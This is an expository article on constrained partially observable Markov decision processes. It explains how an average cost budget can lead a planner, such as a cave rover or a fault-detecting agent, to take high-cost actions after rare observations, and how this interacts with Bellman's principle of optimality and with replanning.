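# Unsafe actions on rare belief histories under average cost limits in partially observable decision problems

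## Planning with hidden states and a cost budget

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose true state it cannot see. The agent uses noisy observations to estimate how likely each state is, and chooses actions that should bring a high total reward over time. The model came out of operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the standard introduction to it for artificial intelligence researchers, and opens with the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes turns too far, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to its sensors, so even with a good map it has to plan without being sure where it is.

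A constrained POMDP, or C-POMDP, adds a second quantity, cost, which can represent wear, energy use, collisions or anything else the designer wants to limit. The agent still tries to maximize reward, but its expected total cost must stay within a budget. Because the budget limits an average, the best policy within it may still take a dangerous action after unfavorable observations. Whether it does depends on what the average is taken over.

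### States, histories and beliefs

A POMDP has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$ and a finite set of observations $O$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it earns a reward $R(s,a)$, the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, and the agent then receives observation $o$ with probability $Z(s',a,o)$. The process is called Markov because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that every action does some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and one that hits a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

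The *history* at step $t$ is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far, $h_t = (a_0, o_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$. Before the first step it is empty. The *belief* $b_t$ is the probability distribution over states given that history, and $b_t(s)$ is the probability it assigns to state $s$. The designer supplies the initial belief $b_0$ as part of the problem. After each action and observation the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

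$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{Z(s',a_t,o_t)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a_t,s')\,b_t(s)}{P(o_t \mid b_t,a_t)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state, given the old belief and the action. The factor $Z$ then weights each new state by how probable the observation is in that state. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, have an example that shows the arithmetic. A rover stands before a tunnel that is rocky with probability 0.5, and its sensor reports the ground correctly 80% of the time. Looking does not change the tunnel, so the sum leaves the 0.5 as it was. If the tunnel is rocky, the sensor reads "rocky" with probability 0.8; if it is clear, the sensor reads "rocky" by mistake with probability 0.2. After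 a "rocky" reading, then,

$$b_1(\text{rocky}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.8.$$

A "clear" reading would have brought the belief down to 0.2. The denominator, 0.5, is the probability, before the rover looks, that the reading will be "rocky". The rover can therefore expect to end up at 0.8 half the time and at 0.2 the other half, which averages to the 0.5 it started from. With any sensor, the average belief after a reading equals the belief before it.

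When the state can change, the sum has a larger effect on the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues use a row of four cells with the goal in the third, where the other three look alike. A robot that is equally likely to be in any of those three moves east. The move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and a wall at either end keeps it where it is. When the robot does not see the goal after moving, its belief in cells one, two and four changes from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot has good reason to think it is in the last cell even though both observations were the same.

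The belief is also a sufficient statistic, meaning that the agent needs nothing else from its history to predict what comes next. Suppose one rover gets a "rocky" reading and then a "clear" one, while another gets the same two readings in the opposite order. If the sensor's errors are independent, both beliefs return to 0.5, and the order of the readings gives no further information about the tunnel. A planner that only maximizes reward can therefore keep the belief and discard the history.

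### Policies and what they are worth

A *policy* $\pi$ specifies what the agent does after every possible history or, where the belief is enough, at every belief. A deterministic policy specifies a single action each time, while a randomised policy specifies a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent draws one.

To compare policies, a planner needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is a discounted sum, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1; at 0.9, a reward ten steps off counts for about a third. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. Kaelbling and colleagues also give it a more concrete reading: the discounted sum is the plain total the agent would expect if the run stopped with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. The value of a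 policy from belief $b$ is then

$$V_R^{\pi}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 \sim b\Big],$$

where $s_0 \sim b$ means that the belief $b$ gives the probabilities of the starting state.

Like rewards, costs depend on the state and action. Each cost $C(s,a)$ is nonnegative, and $V_C^{\pi}(b)$ is the expected discounted sum of costs under policy $\pi$ from belief $b$. A problem may have several kinds of cost, each with its own limit, but one is enough to explain the ideas. Discounting is less natural for costs than for rewards, since fuel burnt next week depletes the supply as much as fuel burnt today. *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs* (Walraven and Spaan, 2018) drops discounting for this reason and adds up rewards and costs over a fixed number of steps.

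### A budget set once, at the start

Solving a C-POMDP means finding the policy that attains

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_R^{\pi}(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^{\pi}(b_0) \le \hat{c},$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the average budget.

Walraven and Spaan object to the simpler approach of subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and solving an ordinary POMDP. The resulting policy isn't guaranteed to stay within any limit, they argue, and often nobody knows beforehand which weight would produce one that does. A budget also lets people state a requirement in units they already use. *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a spoken dialogue system. The designer subtracts 1 unit of reward for every turn of the conversation and assigns a cost of 1 to every conversation that fails. The budget then caps the failure rate, which dialogue engineers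 find far easier to judge than a value function. Another example is a wireless device that borrows a channel from its primary user, where regulators cap the rate of collisions and the aim is to get as much bandwidth as possible under that cap.

Researchers adapted the form from constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the state. Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph covers these at length. Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008) developed an exact method for the version with hidden states in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, with problems such as maintaining bridges and airframes in mind. Inspections are imperfect, so the maintainer never knows a structure's exact condition, and has to keep repair costs down while holding the chance of failure below something like one in a million.

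Unlike the version above, theirs required the limit to hold for every starting state and considered only deterministic policies. Kim and colleagues also objected that, at each stage of the calculation, the method discards any partial plan whose cost exceeds the limit. This in effect imposes the limit at every intermediate step, which a limit on the long-run total does not require. If only the long-run total matters, they are right, and the method can discard the best policy. Kim and colleagues' formulation limits only the expected cost from the initial belief and allows randomised policies.

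This is still the usual form. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn to act safely from images, limits expected cumulative cost from the initial distribution of states. *MUJICA* (2026) formulates the control of wheel-legged robots as a C-POMDP with limits on contact force and the motors. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for agents that must learn a policy from experience, with one limit on expected discounted cost from the initial distribution. The policy may randomise and depend on the whole history.

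In all of these, the constraint applies only to the expected cost from the initial belief, averaged over all possible histories. Once the agent starts acting, the expected cost from its current belief need not be below $\hat{c}$ or any other bound.

The expected cost averages over the states the agent cannot see. If driving over rocks costs 10 and driving over clear ground costs nothing, then entering the tunnel at a belief of 0.5 that it contains rocks has an expected cost of $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. The rover actually incurs a cost of either 10 or 0, and the model does not assume that it finds out which. Kim and colleagues note that a C-POMDP policy does not respond to the costs the agent actually incurs, just as an ordinary POMDP policy does not respond to the rewards. If the designer wants the rover to notice a damaged wheel, the observations have to reflect the damage.

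The average also takes in observations that the agent has yet to make. Let the policy begin with action $a_0$, and let $b^{o}$ be the belief after observation $o$. The expected cost from the start then splits into

$$V_C^{\pi}(b_0) = C(b_0,a_0) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b_0,a_0)\, V_C^{\pi}(b^{o}),$$

where $C(b_0,a_0)$ is the expected cost of the first action. Each later expected cost enters with the probability of the observation that leads to it, so a high cost after an unlikely observation barely moves the total.

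Finally, if the policy randomises, the average also covers its random choices. Kim and colleagues give a small example in which randomising earns more reward. An agent can earn a reward of 1 by taking an action that costs 1 and ends the run. For each step it waits, the opportunity lapses with probability 0.1, and the agent cannot tell whether it has. The action costs 1 either way. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 0.95. A deterministic policy cannot act at once, because that would cost 1. Its best option is to wait one step and then act, which has a discounted cost of 0.9 and an expected discounted reward of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. A randomised policy can act at once with probability 0.95 and otherwise never act, so its expected cost and expected reward are both 0.95.

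The randomised policy is better, and its average cost meets the budget. In 95 runs out of 100 its cost is 1, which is over the budget, but the other five runs have zero cost and bring the average down enough to meet it.

### The cave problem

Ho and colleagues' rover is in a cave and must reach the end of one of two tunnels, A or B. Tunnel A offers the higher expected reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, while tunnel B is certainly clear. Rocky ground damages the wheels at a cost of 10, and clear ground costs nothing. The sensor is right 80% of the time, as before, and the budget for average cost is 5.

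They also give a simpler version with numerical rewards and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The rover can start by taking a safe course that earns 10, costs 5 and ends the run, or it can drive up to the tunnels and take a reading before choosing what to do next. If it then goes through tunnel A, it earns 12 whether or not the ground is rocky, and rocks still cost 10. The budget is again 5. A policy that takes the reading must specify, before the rover moves, what it will do at a belief of 0.8 and at a belief of 0.2.

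## How an average budget permits dangerous actions after some observations

### Solving the cave problem

The expected cost of entering tunnel A depends on what the rover believes. After a "rocky" reading the expected cost is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, and after a "clear" reading it is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. Each reading comes up half the time. A policy that enters tunnel A after either reading therefore has an expected cost, judged from the start, of

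$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5.$$

That cost equals the budget, and the policy earns 12. The safe course also costs 5 but earns only 10. Taking tunnel B instead of tunnel A after one of the readings would lower the average reward below 12, as would choosing at random between the safe course and the tunnels. So the best policy within the budget is to enter tunnel A whatever the sensor reads.

Half the time, the rover drives into a tunnel that it believes is rocky with probability 0.8, at an expected cost of 8 against a budget of 5. It has incurred no cost by then, and tunnel B would have kept it within the budget. Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*: after some observations, the policy exceeds the budget to earn more reward, even though a lower-cost action would have met it. They attribute the behavior to the low probability of a "rocky" reading, but in their own example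 that probability is one half. Offsetting requires only that the other histories cost less than the budget, so the costly history need not be rare. In the cave, the expected cost is 3 below the budget after a "clear" reading, which offsets the 3 above it after a "rocky" one.

The policy also makes no use of the sensor. A rover that entered tunnel A without reading the sensor would do so at a belief of 0.5, with the same expected cost of 5 and the same reward of 12. Both rovers meet the average budget, although one of them enters despite a warning.

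Even with a perfect sensor, the best policy would still enter tunnel A every time. In half the runs, the sensor would show that the tunnel was rocky, and the rover would enter despite a guaranteed cost of 10. In the other half, it would incur no cost, so the average would still be 5.

### How much cost a single history can carry

The same reasoning gives a limit for any history. Suppose a policy reaches history $h$ with probability $p$. Let $x$ be the expected total cost of runs that pass through $h$, and let $y$ be the expected total cost of all other runs. The average budget requires

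$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y \le \hat{c},$$

and solving for $x$ gives

$$x \le \hat{c} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,(\hat{c} - y).$$

On average, each of the other runs leaves $\hat{c}-y$ of the budget unused, and there are $(1-p)/p$ such runs for every run through $h$. In the cave, $p$ is 0.5 and $y$ is 2, so the limit after a "rocky" reading is $5 + 1 \times 3 = 8$, which equals the cost of entering the tunnel.

As long as the other runs leave something unspent, the limit grows without bound as $p$ shrinks. With a budget of 1 and other runs that cost 0.2 on average, it grows as follows:

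| Probability of the history | Other runs for each run through it | Most that the history may cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 16.2 |
| 0.005 | 199 | 160.2 |

If the other runs cost more than the budget, the second term is negative and the history has to cost less than $\hat{c}$ to make up for them.

When the other runs have zero cost, the limit is $\hat{c}/p$. *BCPPO* (2026), on agents that learn from experience, gives the example of a policy that has zero cost in 95% of runs and cost $L$ in the rest. Its average cost is $0.05L$, so $L$ can be as much as twenty times the budget. Discounting raises the limit further for later costs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit for a history ten steps from the start is nearly three times as high as it would be without discounting.

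Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, derive an equivalent limit for problems in which the agent sees the state. They illustrate it with a lottery in which a person should expect to be broke no more than 30% of the time. Someone who loses can buy a yacht or do without, and someone who wins can save the money or squander it. A loser who does without the yacht is broke 20% of the time, which is 0.1 below the limit. If one person in a hundred wins, there are 99 losers for every winner, and the limit on the winner's share of time broke is $0.3 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.2$. No share of time can exceed 1, so the constraint rules out nothing for the winner, and the best policy is to squander the money. Winning is so unlikely, they write, that "once we win we can do whatever we like"; the winner's wealth does not affect the limit.

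Researchers who train agents by trial and error have a related worry about averages. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a limit on expected cost lets a policy balance rare catastrophes against many safe runs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in each of the other ten, so its average cost of 10 is within the budget of 25. These are the costs the runs actually incurred, and a high-cost run may simply have been unlucky. The rover in the cave receives a warning before it acts, and the 8 is its expected cost given that warning.

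### An alarm that the best policy ignores

The budget permits a history's cost to reach this limit, though whether the best policy goes that far depends on how much reward it can gain. In the cave, the amounts are fairly close, at 8 against a budget of 5, but the gap can be much larger when an observation is rare.

Suppose an agent must decide whether to proceed with a job or stop. If there is a hidden fault, proceeding costs 20. With probability 0.95 a detector reads "clear", which brings the agent's belief in a fault to 0.01 and the expected cost of proceeding to 0.2. With probability 0.05 it sounds an alarm, which brings the belief to 0.6 and the expected cost to 12. Proceeding earns 10 in either case, stopping earns and costs nothing, and the average budget is 1.

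If the agent always proceeds, its expected cost is

$$0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 12 = 0.19 + 0.60 = 0.79,$$

which is within the budget, and its reward is 10. If it stopped at every alarm, its expected cost would be only 0.19, but its expected reward would fall to 9.5. The best policy therefore ignores the alarm. For an extra 0.5 of average reward, the agent takes an action with an expected cost of twelve times the budget. As the table above shows, that cost could rise to 16.2 before the budget ruled the action out.

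After an alarm, the agent incurs an expected cost of 12 to earn a reward of 10. A C-POMDP allows this because it limits cost rather than subtracting it from reward. Cost matters only if it could exceed the budget, and here 0.21 of the budget is left over even when the agent ignores every alarm.

### The cost price

When the budget is too small for everything the agent would like to do, the planner has to choose which costs are worth incurring. It does so through the *cost price* $\lambda$, the amount of reward it demands for one unit of expected cost. In mathematical terms, $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget constraint. Instead of imposing the budget as a limit, the planner charges for cost and maximizes

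$$V_R^{\pi}(b_0) - \lambda\,\big(V_C^{\pi}(b_0) - \hat{c}\big).$$

The term $\lambda\hat{c}$ is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the choice between them. For a given $\lambda$, the planner only has to solve an ordinary POMDP with reward $R(s,a) - \lambda\,C(s,a)$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is zero if the budget has slack, and it rises as the budget gets tighter.

The price explains why the agent is willing to ignore an alarm. Take a history that occurs with probability $p$, and an action that would add $\Delta r$ to the expected reward from that point on and $\Delta c$ to the expected cost, compared with the alternative. Leaving aside discounting, which scales both amounts equally, the action changes the planner's total by

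$$p\,(\Delta r - \lambda\,\Delta c).$$

Since $p$ is positive, it cancels out, and the action is worth taking whenever $\Delta r > \lambda\,\Delta c$, that is, whenever it earns more than $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The decision therefore depends on the ratio of reward to cost, not on the probability of the history or the size of the cost alone. Proceeding after an alarm earns $10/12$, or about 0.83, per unit of cost. An action that earned 1,000 at an expected cost of 1,200 would have the same ratio, so the planner would treat the two alike at any given $\lambda$.

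Costs that the agent has already incurred do not affect its decision either. With a fixed penalty per unit of cost, the problem is an ordinary POMDP, so the agent needs only its current belief to choose its next action, whether it has incurred high costs so far or none.

The probability of a history does affect how much of the budget an action uses up, and through that it affects the price. In the alarm example, proceeding after a "clear" reading earns $10/0.2 = 50$ per unit of cost, far more than proceeding after an alarm. The planner therefore spends the budget on "clear" readings first and on alarms with whatever is left:

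| Average budget | Cost price | Proceeds after "clear" | Proceeds after an alarm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always | always | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | always | 52% of the time | 9.76 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 53% of the time | never | 5 |

With a budget of 0.5, proceeding after every "clear" reading uses 0.19 and leaves 0.31. Ignoring every alarm would use another 0.60, so the agent can ignore up to about 52% of them ($0.31/0.60$).

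Making the alarm rarer makes the agent more likely to ignore it. If the probability of an alarm fell from 5% to 0.5% and the costs stayed the same, always proceeding would have an expected cost of $0.995 \times 0.2 + 0.005 \times 12 \approx 0.26$. This is within the budget of 0.5, so the best policy would ignore every alarm instead of about half of them, even though each alarm would be just as serious as before.

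### Why the best policy may randomise

With a budget of 0.5, the penalty per unit of cost equals the reward the agent gains per unit of cost by ignoring an alarm. Proceeding and stopping are then equally good once the penalty is counted. The budget determines how often the agent should do each, and the agent has to randomise to get that proportion right.

Walraven and Spaan's method, which builds on one that Yost and Washburn published in 2000, finds the right penalty $\lambda$ per unit of cost iteratively. It keeps a list of policies and uses a linear program to choose the probability of using each one, maximizing expected reward while keeping expected cost within the budget. The linear program also gives $\lambda$, the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring. The planner then solves the ordinary POMDP with reward $R - \lambda C$, adds the resulting policy to the list and runs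 the linear program again. It stops when $\lambda$ no longer changes.

For the alarm example with a budget of 0.5, the calculation takes only a few rounds. The list starts with the lowest-cost policy, never proceeding, which uses none of the budget, so the price is zero. At that price, the best policy is to always proceed, which earns 10 and costs 0.79. The linear program can use this policy 63% of the time without exceeding the budget, for an expected reward of 6.33, and the price rises to $10/0.79 \approx 12.7$.

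At that price, the charge for proceeding is about 2.5 after a "clear" reading and 152 after an alarm, while the reward is 10 in both cases. The planner therefore adds a policy that stops only for alarms, which earns 9.5 and costs 0.19. The linear program now uses "always proceed" with probability 0.52 and "stop for alarms" with probability 0.48. Always proceeding earns 0.5 more and costs 0.60 more than stopping for alarms, so the new price is $0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$. No other policy does better at this price, so the calculation ends.

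The agent randomly picks one of the two policies before each run and follows it throughout. In 52% of runs it follows a policy that ignores the alarm completely, and in the rest it follows one that always stops. The expected cost averages 0.5 across runs, although neither policy has that expected cost on its own.

Two policies are always enough for a single agent with one budget. The linear program has only two constraints, the budget and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and it has an optimal solution with no more positive probabilities than constraints. Walraven and Spaan extend this argument to agents that share a budget and show that at most one of them needs to randomise. In the method of Kim and colleagues, an agent with $K$ separate budgets may have to randomise among as many as $K+1$ options at a given belief.

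### Why neither a better solver nor a deterministic policy helps

In the cave problem, the optimal solution is to send the rover into tunnel A after either reading, even when the tunnel is probably rocky. Walraven and Spaan prove that their method finds an optimal solution if it solves each ordinary POMDP exactly. A solver that kept the rover out after a "rocky" reading would give up reward that the budget allows. Ho and colleagues point out that this behavior comes from the way a C-POMDP states the problem, so a better solver would not remove it. When they ran a version of Walraven and Spaan's method on the cave problem, it earned the full 12 and went over budget in about half the runs.

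The early method of Isom and colleagues, which in effect imposes the limit at every step, would have avoided the rocky tunnel by ruling out tunnel A at a belief of 0.8, leaving the safe course as the best option. The rover would lose 2 units of reward but never enter a tunnel when the expected cost is 8. To prevent offsetting deliberately, the designer has to change the problem itself, for example by requiring a cost limit to hold after every history.

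This problem can also arise when the agent sees the state perfectly. Gan and Mandal (2026) study this case in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* and object that a policy can meet an average budget and still behave unacceptably after certain histories.

Ruling out randomised policies would stop an agent from drawing a dangerous policy at random, but it would not solve the problem. The best policy in the cave is already deterministic, and so is the policy that ignores every alarm when the budget is 1. In both cases, uncertainty about which observation will come up is enough to let low costs after some observations offset high costs after others.

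Even with a budget of 0.5, where the best policy does randomise, the ban on randomising prevents the agent from ignoring some alarms only because they happen to sound the same. A deterministic agent must then either ignore every alarm or stop for every alarm, and ignoring them all would raise its expected cost to 0.79, which is over the budget. If the alarm instead has two tones, each with probability 0.025 and neither carrying information about the fault, a deterministic policy can use the tone as a coin toss, proceeding after the high tone and stopping after the low one. Its expected cost is $0.19 + 0.025 \times 12 = 0.49$, which is within the budget, and it earns 9.75, almost as much as the randomised policy.

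A sensor with many possible readings gives a deterministic policy many such differences to use. Kim and colleagues cite a result by Feinberg and Piunovskiy for the limiting case. In fully observed problems where no single state has a positive probability, deterministic policies can do as well as randomised ones.

### When averaging is what the designer wants

Whether offsetting is a fault depends on what the cost stands for. The numbers in the alarm example also fit the maintenance of many bridges, one of the uses Walraven and Spaan have in mind. Suppose a city has 1,000 bridges and a budget of 1 per bridge. Inspectors find that 95% are sound and need upkeep costing 0.2 each, and that the other 5% have cracks and need repairs costing 12 each. Repairing a cracked bridge corresponds to proceeding after an alarm, and keeping a bridge open is worth 10.

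The expected bill is 790 out of a budget of 1,000, so the city should pay for the repairs. A rule that no bridge may cost more than 1 would close all the cracked ones and leave most of the money unspent. The city can use its savings on sound bridges to repair the cracked ones. Similarly, an online advertiser has a fixed sum to divide among many users and wants to spend more on those who are likely to respond.

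Every agent faces the same cost price, so money goes wherever it earns the most per unit, however unusual the case is. This caused trouble with the alarm, but it is useful here. The price also makes planning easier. Only the budget connects the bridges, so once $\lambda$ is known, Walraven and Spaan's method can plan for each bridge separately and add up the results.

In some applications the requirement itself is an average. A regulator that caps the collision rate on a radio channel cares about the total over many transmissions. An operator who wants a telephone dialogue system to succeed on 90% of calls accepts that some callers will have a worse chance than others. Limiting the chance of failure after every history could make the system give up on difficult calls that it might have completed.

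Averaging over a fleet works well only if the fleet is large enough, because the constraint limits the expected bill, while the actual bill depends on how many bridges have cracks. If cracks occur independently, the city with 1,000 bridges will go over its budget less than 1% of the time. A town with 100 bridges and the same budget per bridge can pay for only six cracked ones, and it will have more than six about 23% of the time, so it needs a reserve or a lower limit on its expected bill.

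An average limit on energy use suits some problems but not others. A company that pays the electricity bill for a warehouse full of robots can let one robot use more on a hard job, because others will use less. Kim and colleagues also mention a robot that has to do as much as it can on a limited battery. If that robot needs 8 units of energy and has only 5 left, it will stop, even if it would have used very little after a different sensor reading.

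The rover is in the same position. A designer with a hundred rovers and plenty of spare wheels might accept an average of 5. A single rover gets one reading, and after it reads "rocky", it can no longer make a low-risk run through a tunnel that is probably clear. If the rover planned again at that point with the same budget of 5, it would stay out of tunnel A.

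## Why the plan stops being optimal once the observation arrives

After a "rocky" reading, a rover that replans stays out of tunnel A, while a rover that follows its original plan goes in, even though both have the same model and belief. Without a cost limit, they would make the same choice, because a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal after every observation that can follow.

### Bellman's principle of optimality

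This property is *Bellman's principle of optimality*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who set it out in the 1950s. Whatever the first action and whatever observation follows, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal for the situation the agent is then in. In a POMDP without constraints, the highest expected reward from belief $b$ satisfies

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b^o) \Big].$$

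Here $V^*(b^o)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from belief $b^o$, however it reached that belief. A planner can therefore work backwards, making the last decisions first and using their values to choose the earlier actions. The problem has *optimal substructure*, meaning that its best solution contains the best solutions to its parts, and the planner can solve each part separately.

Without a cost limit, the principle of optimality holds because rewards add up. If the rover could earn more after a "rocky" reading, it could change its actions there without affecting what it earns after a "clear" one. Under an average cost limit, the same change also affects how much cost the rover can incur after a "clear" reading.

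In the cave, if the plan after "clear" had an expected cost of 3 instead of 2, the limit after "rocky" would fall from 8 to 7. The rover could then no longer enter tunnel A every time it read "rocky", even though the rocks, the sensor and the reward would be the same. Whether tunnel A is the right choice after "rocky" therefore depends on what the rover would have done after "clear".

Ho and colleagues consider how to state the decision after a reading as a separate problem. If the budget still applies from the start, the problem includes the costs of all the other histories. If it applies from the current belief instead, the problem is different and can have a different answer. The planner could also take the rest of the policy as given, but this is guaranteed to give the right answer only if the rest is already optimal.

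Fixing the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ removes part of the difficulty, because the planner then solves an ordinary POMDP, to which Bellman's principle applies. But $\lambda$ alone does not determine how the agent should break ties, such as the one between proceeding and stopping in the alarm example with a budget of 0.5. To work out how often the agent should do each, the planner needs the costs of all the histories. Chong and colleagues also point out that a policy that is optimal for a given $\lambda$ may not meet the original limit from every later state.

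### Haviv's example

In *On constrained Markov decision processes*, Haviv (1996) showed that the principle can fail even when the agent sees the state. In his example, reward and cost are averages per step over an infinite run. The process eventually enters one of three *chains*, groups of states that it can never leave. Some states in each chain are bad, and the expected share of time spent in them must not exceed 0.125.

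From the starting state $x$, the process moves to chain 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a state $y$. The agent makes its only decision at $y$, where action $a$ leads to chain 2 and action $b$ to chain 3.

| Chain | How the process gets there | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by chance, from $x$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | action $a$ at $y$ | 10 | at most 0.05 |
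| 3 | action $b$ at $y$ | 20 | 0.1 |

Judged from $x$, a plan to take $b$ has an expected share of

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15,$$

which is over the limit, so the agent has to plan on $a$. Once it reaches $y$, however, it can no longer enter chain 1. Action $b$ now leads to a share of 0.1, which is under 0.125, and earns twice as much as $a$. An agent that started at $y$ with the same limit would choose $b$.

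The low cost after a "clear" reading lets the cave rover take an action that would otherwise exceed its cost limit, whereas the high cost of chain 1 in Haviv's example prevents the agent from taking an action that would otherwise be within the limit.

The same structure arises when an agent has to reach a target while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe region low. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that such problems always have more than one chain, because a run can end in two separate places, the target or the unsafe region. It therefore treats the problem as a zero-sum game over reward and constraint, and adapts a standard learning algorithm to solve it.

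### The same plan under a different limit

Chong and colleagues reply that the principle does not require the later problem to have the same limit. Chain 1 exceeds the limit by 0.075, and the process is as likely to enter it as to reach $y$, so the plan from $y$ has to stay 0.075 below the limit to compensate. They call this adjustment the "residual slackness" of the constraint. It lowers the limit at $y$ to 0.05, which rules out action $b$ and makes action $a$ optimal, as in the original plan.

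A substitution shows why this works. If another plan from $y$ stayed within 0.05 and earned more, the agent could adopt it at $y$ and leave everything else unchanged. The average cost from $x$ would still be within 0.125 and the reward would be higher, so the original plan could not have been optimal. Chong and colleagues' proof assumes that all the chains have the same average value per step once weighted cost is subtracted from reward. The substitution argument does not need this assumption, which fails in Haviv's example because chain 1 earns nothing and exceeds the limit, while chain 2 earns 10 and stays below it.

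For the rover, the adjusted limit after a "rocky" reading is 8. Tunnel A is optimal under that limit, so the principle holds in this form, but the rover still drives into a tunnel it believes is probably rocky.

Chong and colleagues doubt that their answer would satisfy Haviv, because a limit arguably should not depend on what might have happened earlier. They use their lottery to show how far it can move. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, work through it with these numbers:

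| Outcome and choice | Reward | Share of time broke |
|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win and save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose and buy a yacht | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose and do without | 10 | 0.2 |

If the probability of winning is $\varepsilon$, a plan to squander after a win and do without the yacht after a loss is within the limit of 0.3 when

$$\varepsilon + 0.2\,(1-\varepsilon) \le 0.3,$$

that is, when $\varepsilon \le 1/8$. Chong and colleagues give a threshold of 1/11, the point at which the extra slack alone reaches 1. But the winner also has the original 0.3, so an extra 0.7 is enough.

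Squandering is then the best choice only among deterministic plans. It adds 20 to the reward for an extra 0.95 of cost, or about 21 per unit of cost, while the yacht adds 10 for an extra 0.2, or 50 per unit. A planner that can randomise therefore uses the slack on yachts first. If the probability of winning is 0.1, the best policy is to save after every win and buy the yacht after 64% of losses. Losers are then broke 33% of the time on average, which is over the limit, but winners are broke only 5% of the time, which keeps the overall average within it.

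### A limit on every run

Haviv's remedy is a *sample-path constraint*, which requires every run to meet the limit, except for a set of runs with total probability zero. Low-cost runs can no longer compensate for high-cost ones, which in the lottery rules out squandering the money after a win or buying the yacht after a loss. A policy meets the constraint from the start exactly when it meets it from every state it can reach. Ross and Varadarajan (1991) had already studied such limits on long-run average cost in *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint*.

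In Haviv's example, however, no policy meets the constraint. Half of all runs enter chain 1, where the share of time in bad states is 0.2, and the agent can do nothing to prevent it. Chong and colleagues write that Haviv acknowledges this but does not offer a solution.

Hidden states also make it difficult to limit the cost of every run. If every run of the cave problem had to cost at most 5, the rover could not enter tunnel A while there was any chance of rocks, since rocks cost 10. Suppose it could take five readings with independent errors, and all came back "clear". Its belief that the tunnel was rocky would be 1 in 1,025 and the expected cost of entering about 0.01, but it still could not enter. Ho and colleagues consider such limits too conservative for agents that are always somewhat uncertain about the state.

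Chong and colleagues propose that constraints should apply only to the consequences of decisions. In Haviv's example, the agent chooses between chains 2 and 3 but cannot influence chain 1. If chain 1 is exempt and the limit of 0.125 applies separately to chains 2 and 3, the agent can choose $b$. That choice is optimal whether the agent plans from $x$ or from $y$.

But the overall share of time in bad states is then 0.15. If 0.125 was a limit on the total, such as one set by a regulator, the agent now exceeds it. In that case, the original plan was right to avoid $b$, because the agent had to compensate for a cost it could not prevent. The proposal suits a designer who wants to judge each decision by what can still follow from it. In the cave example, it would keep the rover out of tunnel A after a "rocky" reading, because the rover can still choose its tunnel even though it had no control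 over the reading.

### Replanning in the cave

Robots often replan because their models are imperfect and a new plan can use the latest observation. If the problem obeys Bellman's principle and the model is right, replanning does no harm, because the new plan is as good as the rest of the old one. Under an average cost limit, replanning can make the agent worse off.

The rover's original plan earns 12. Suppose instead that it replans after the reading, again with a budget of 5. If the reading is "clear", tunnel A is within the budget, so the rover enters it and earns 12. If the reading is "rocky", tunnel A is over the budget, so the rover switches to tunnel B.

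The "clear" runs contribute $0.5 \times 12 = 6$ to the expected reward. Ho and colleagues measured an average of 6.12 for a solver that replans, which implies that tunnel B adds almost nothing. The safe course is worth 10, but the rover passes it up to start a plan that it abandons half the time.

If the rover knew that it would replan, it would compare 6 with 10 and take the safe course at the start.

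| Rover | First move | After "rocky" | After "clear" | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its original plan | take a reading | tunnel A | tunnel A | 12 |
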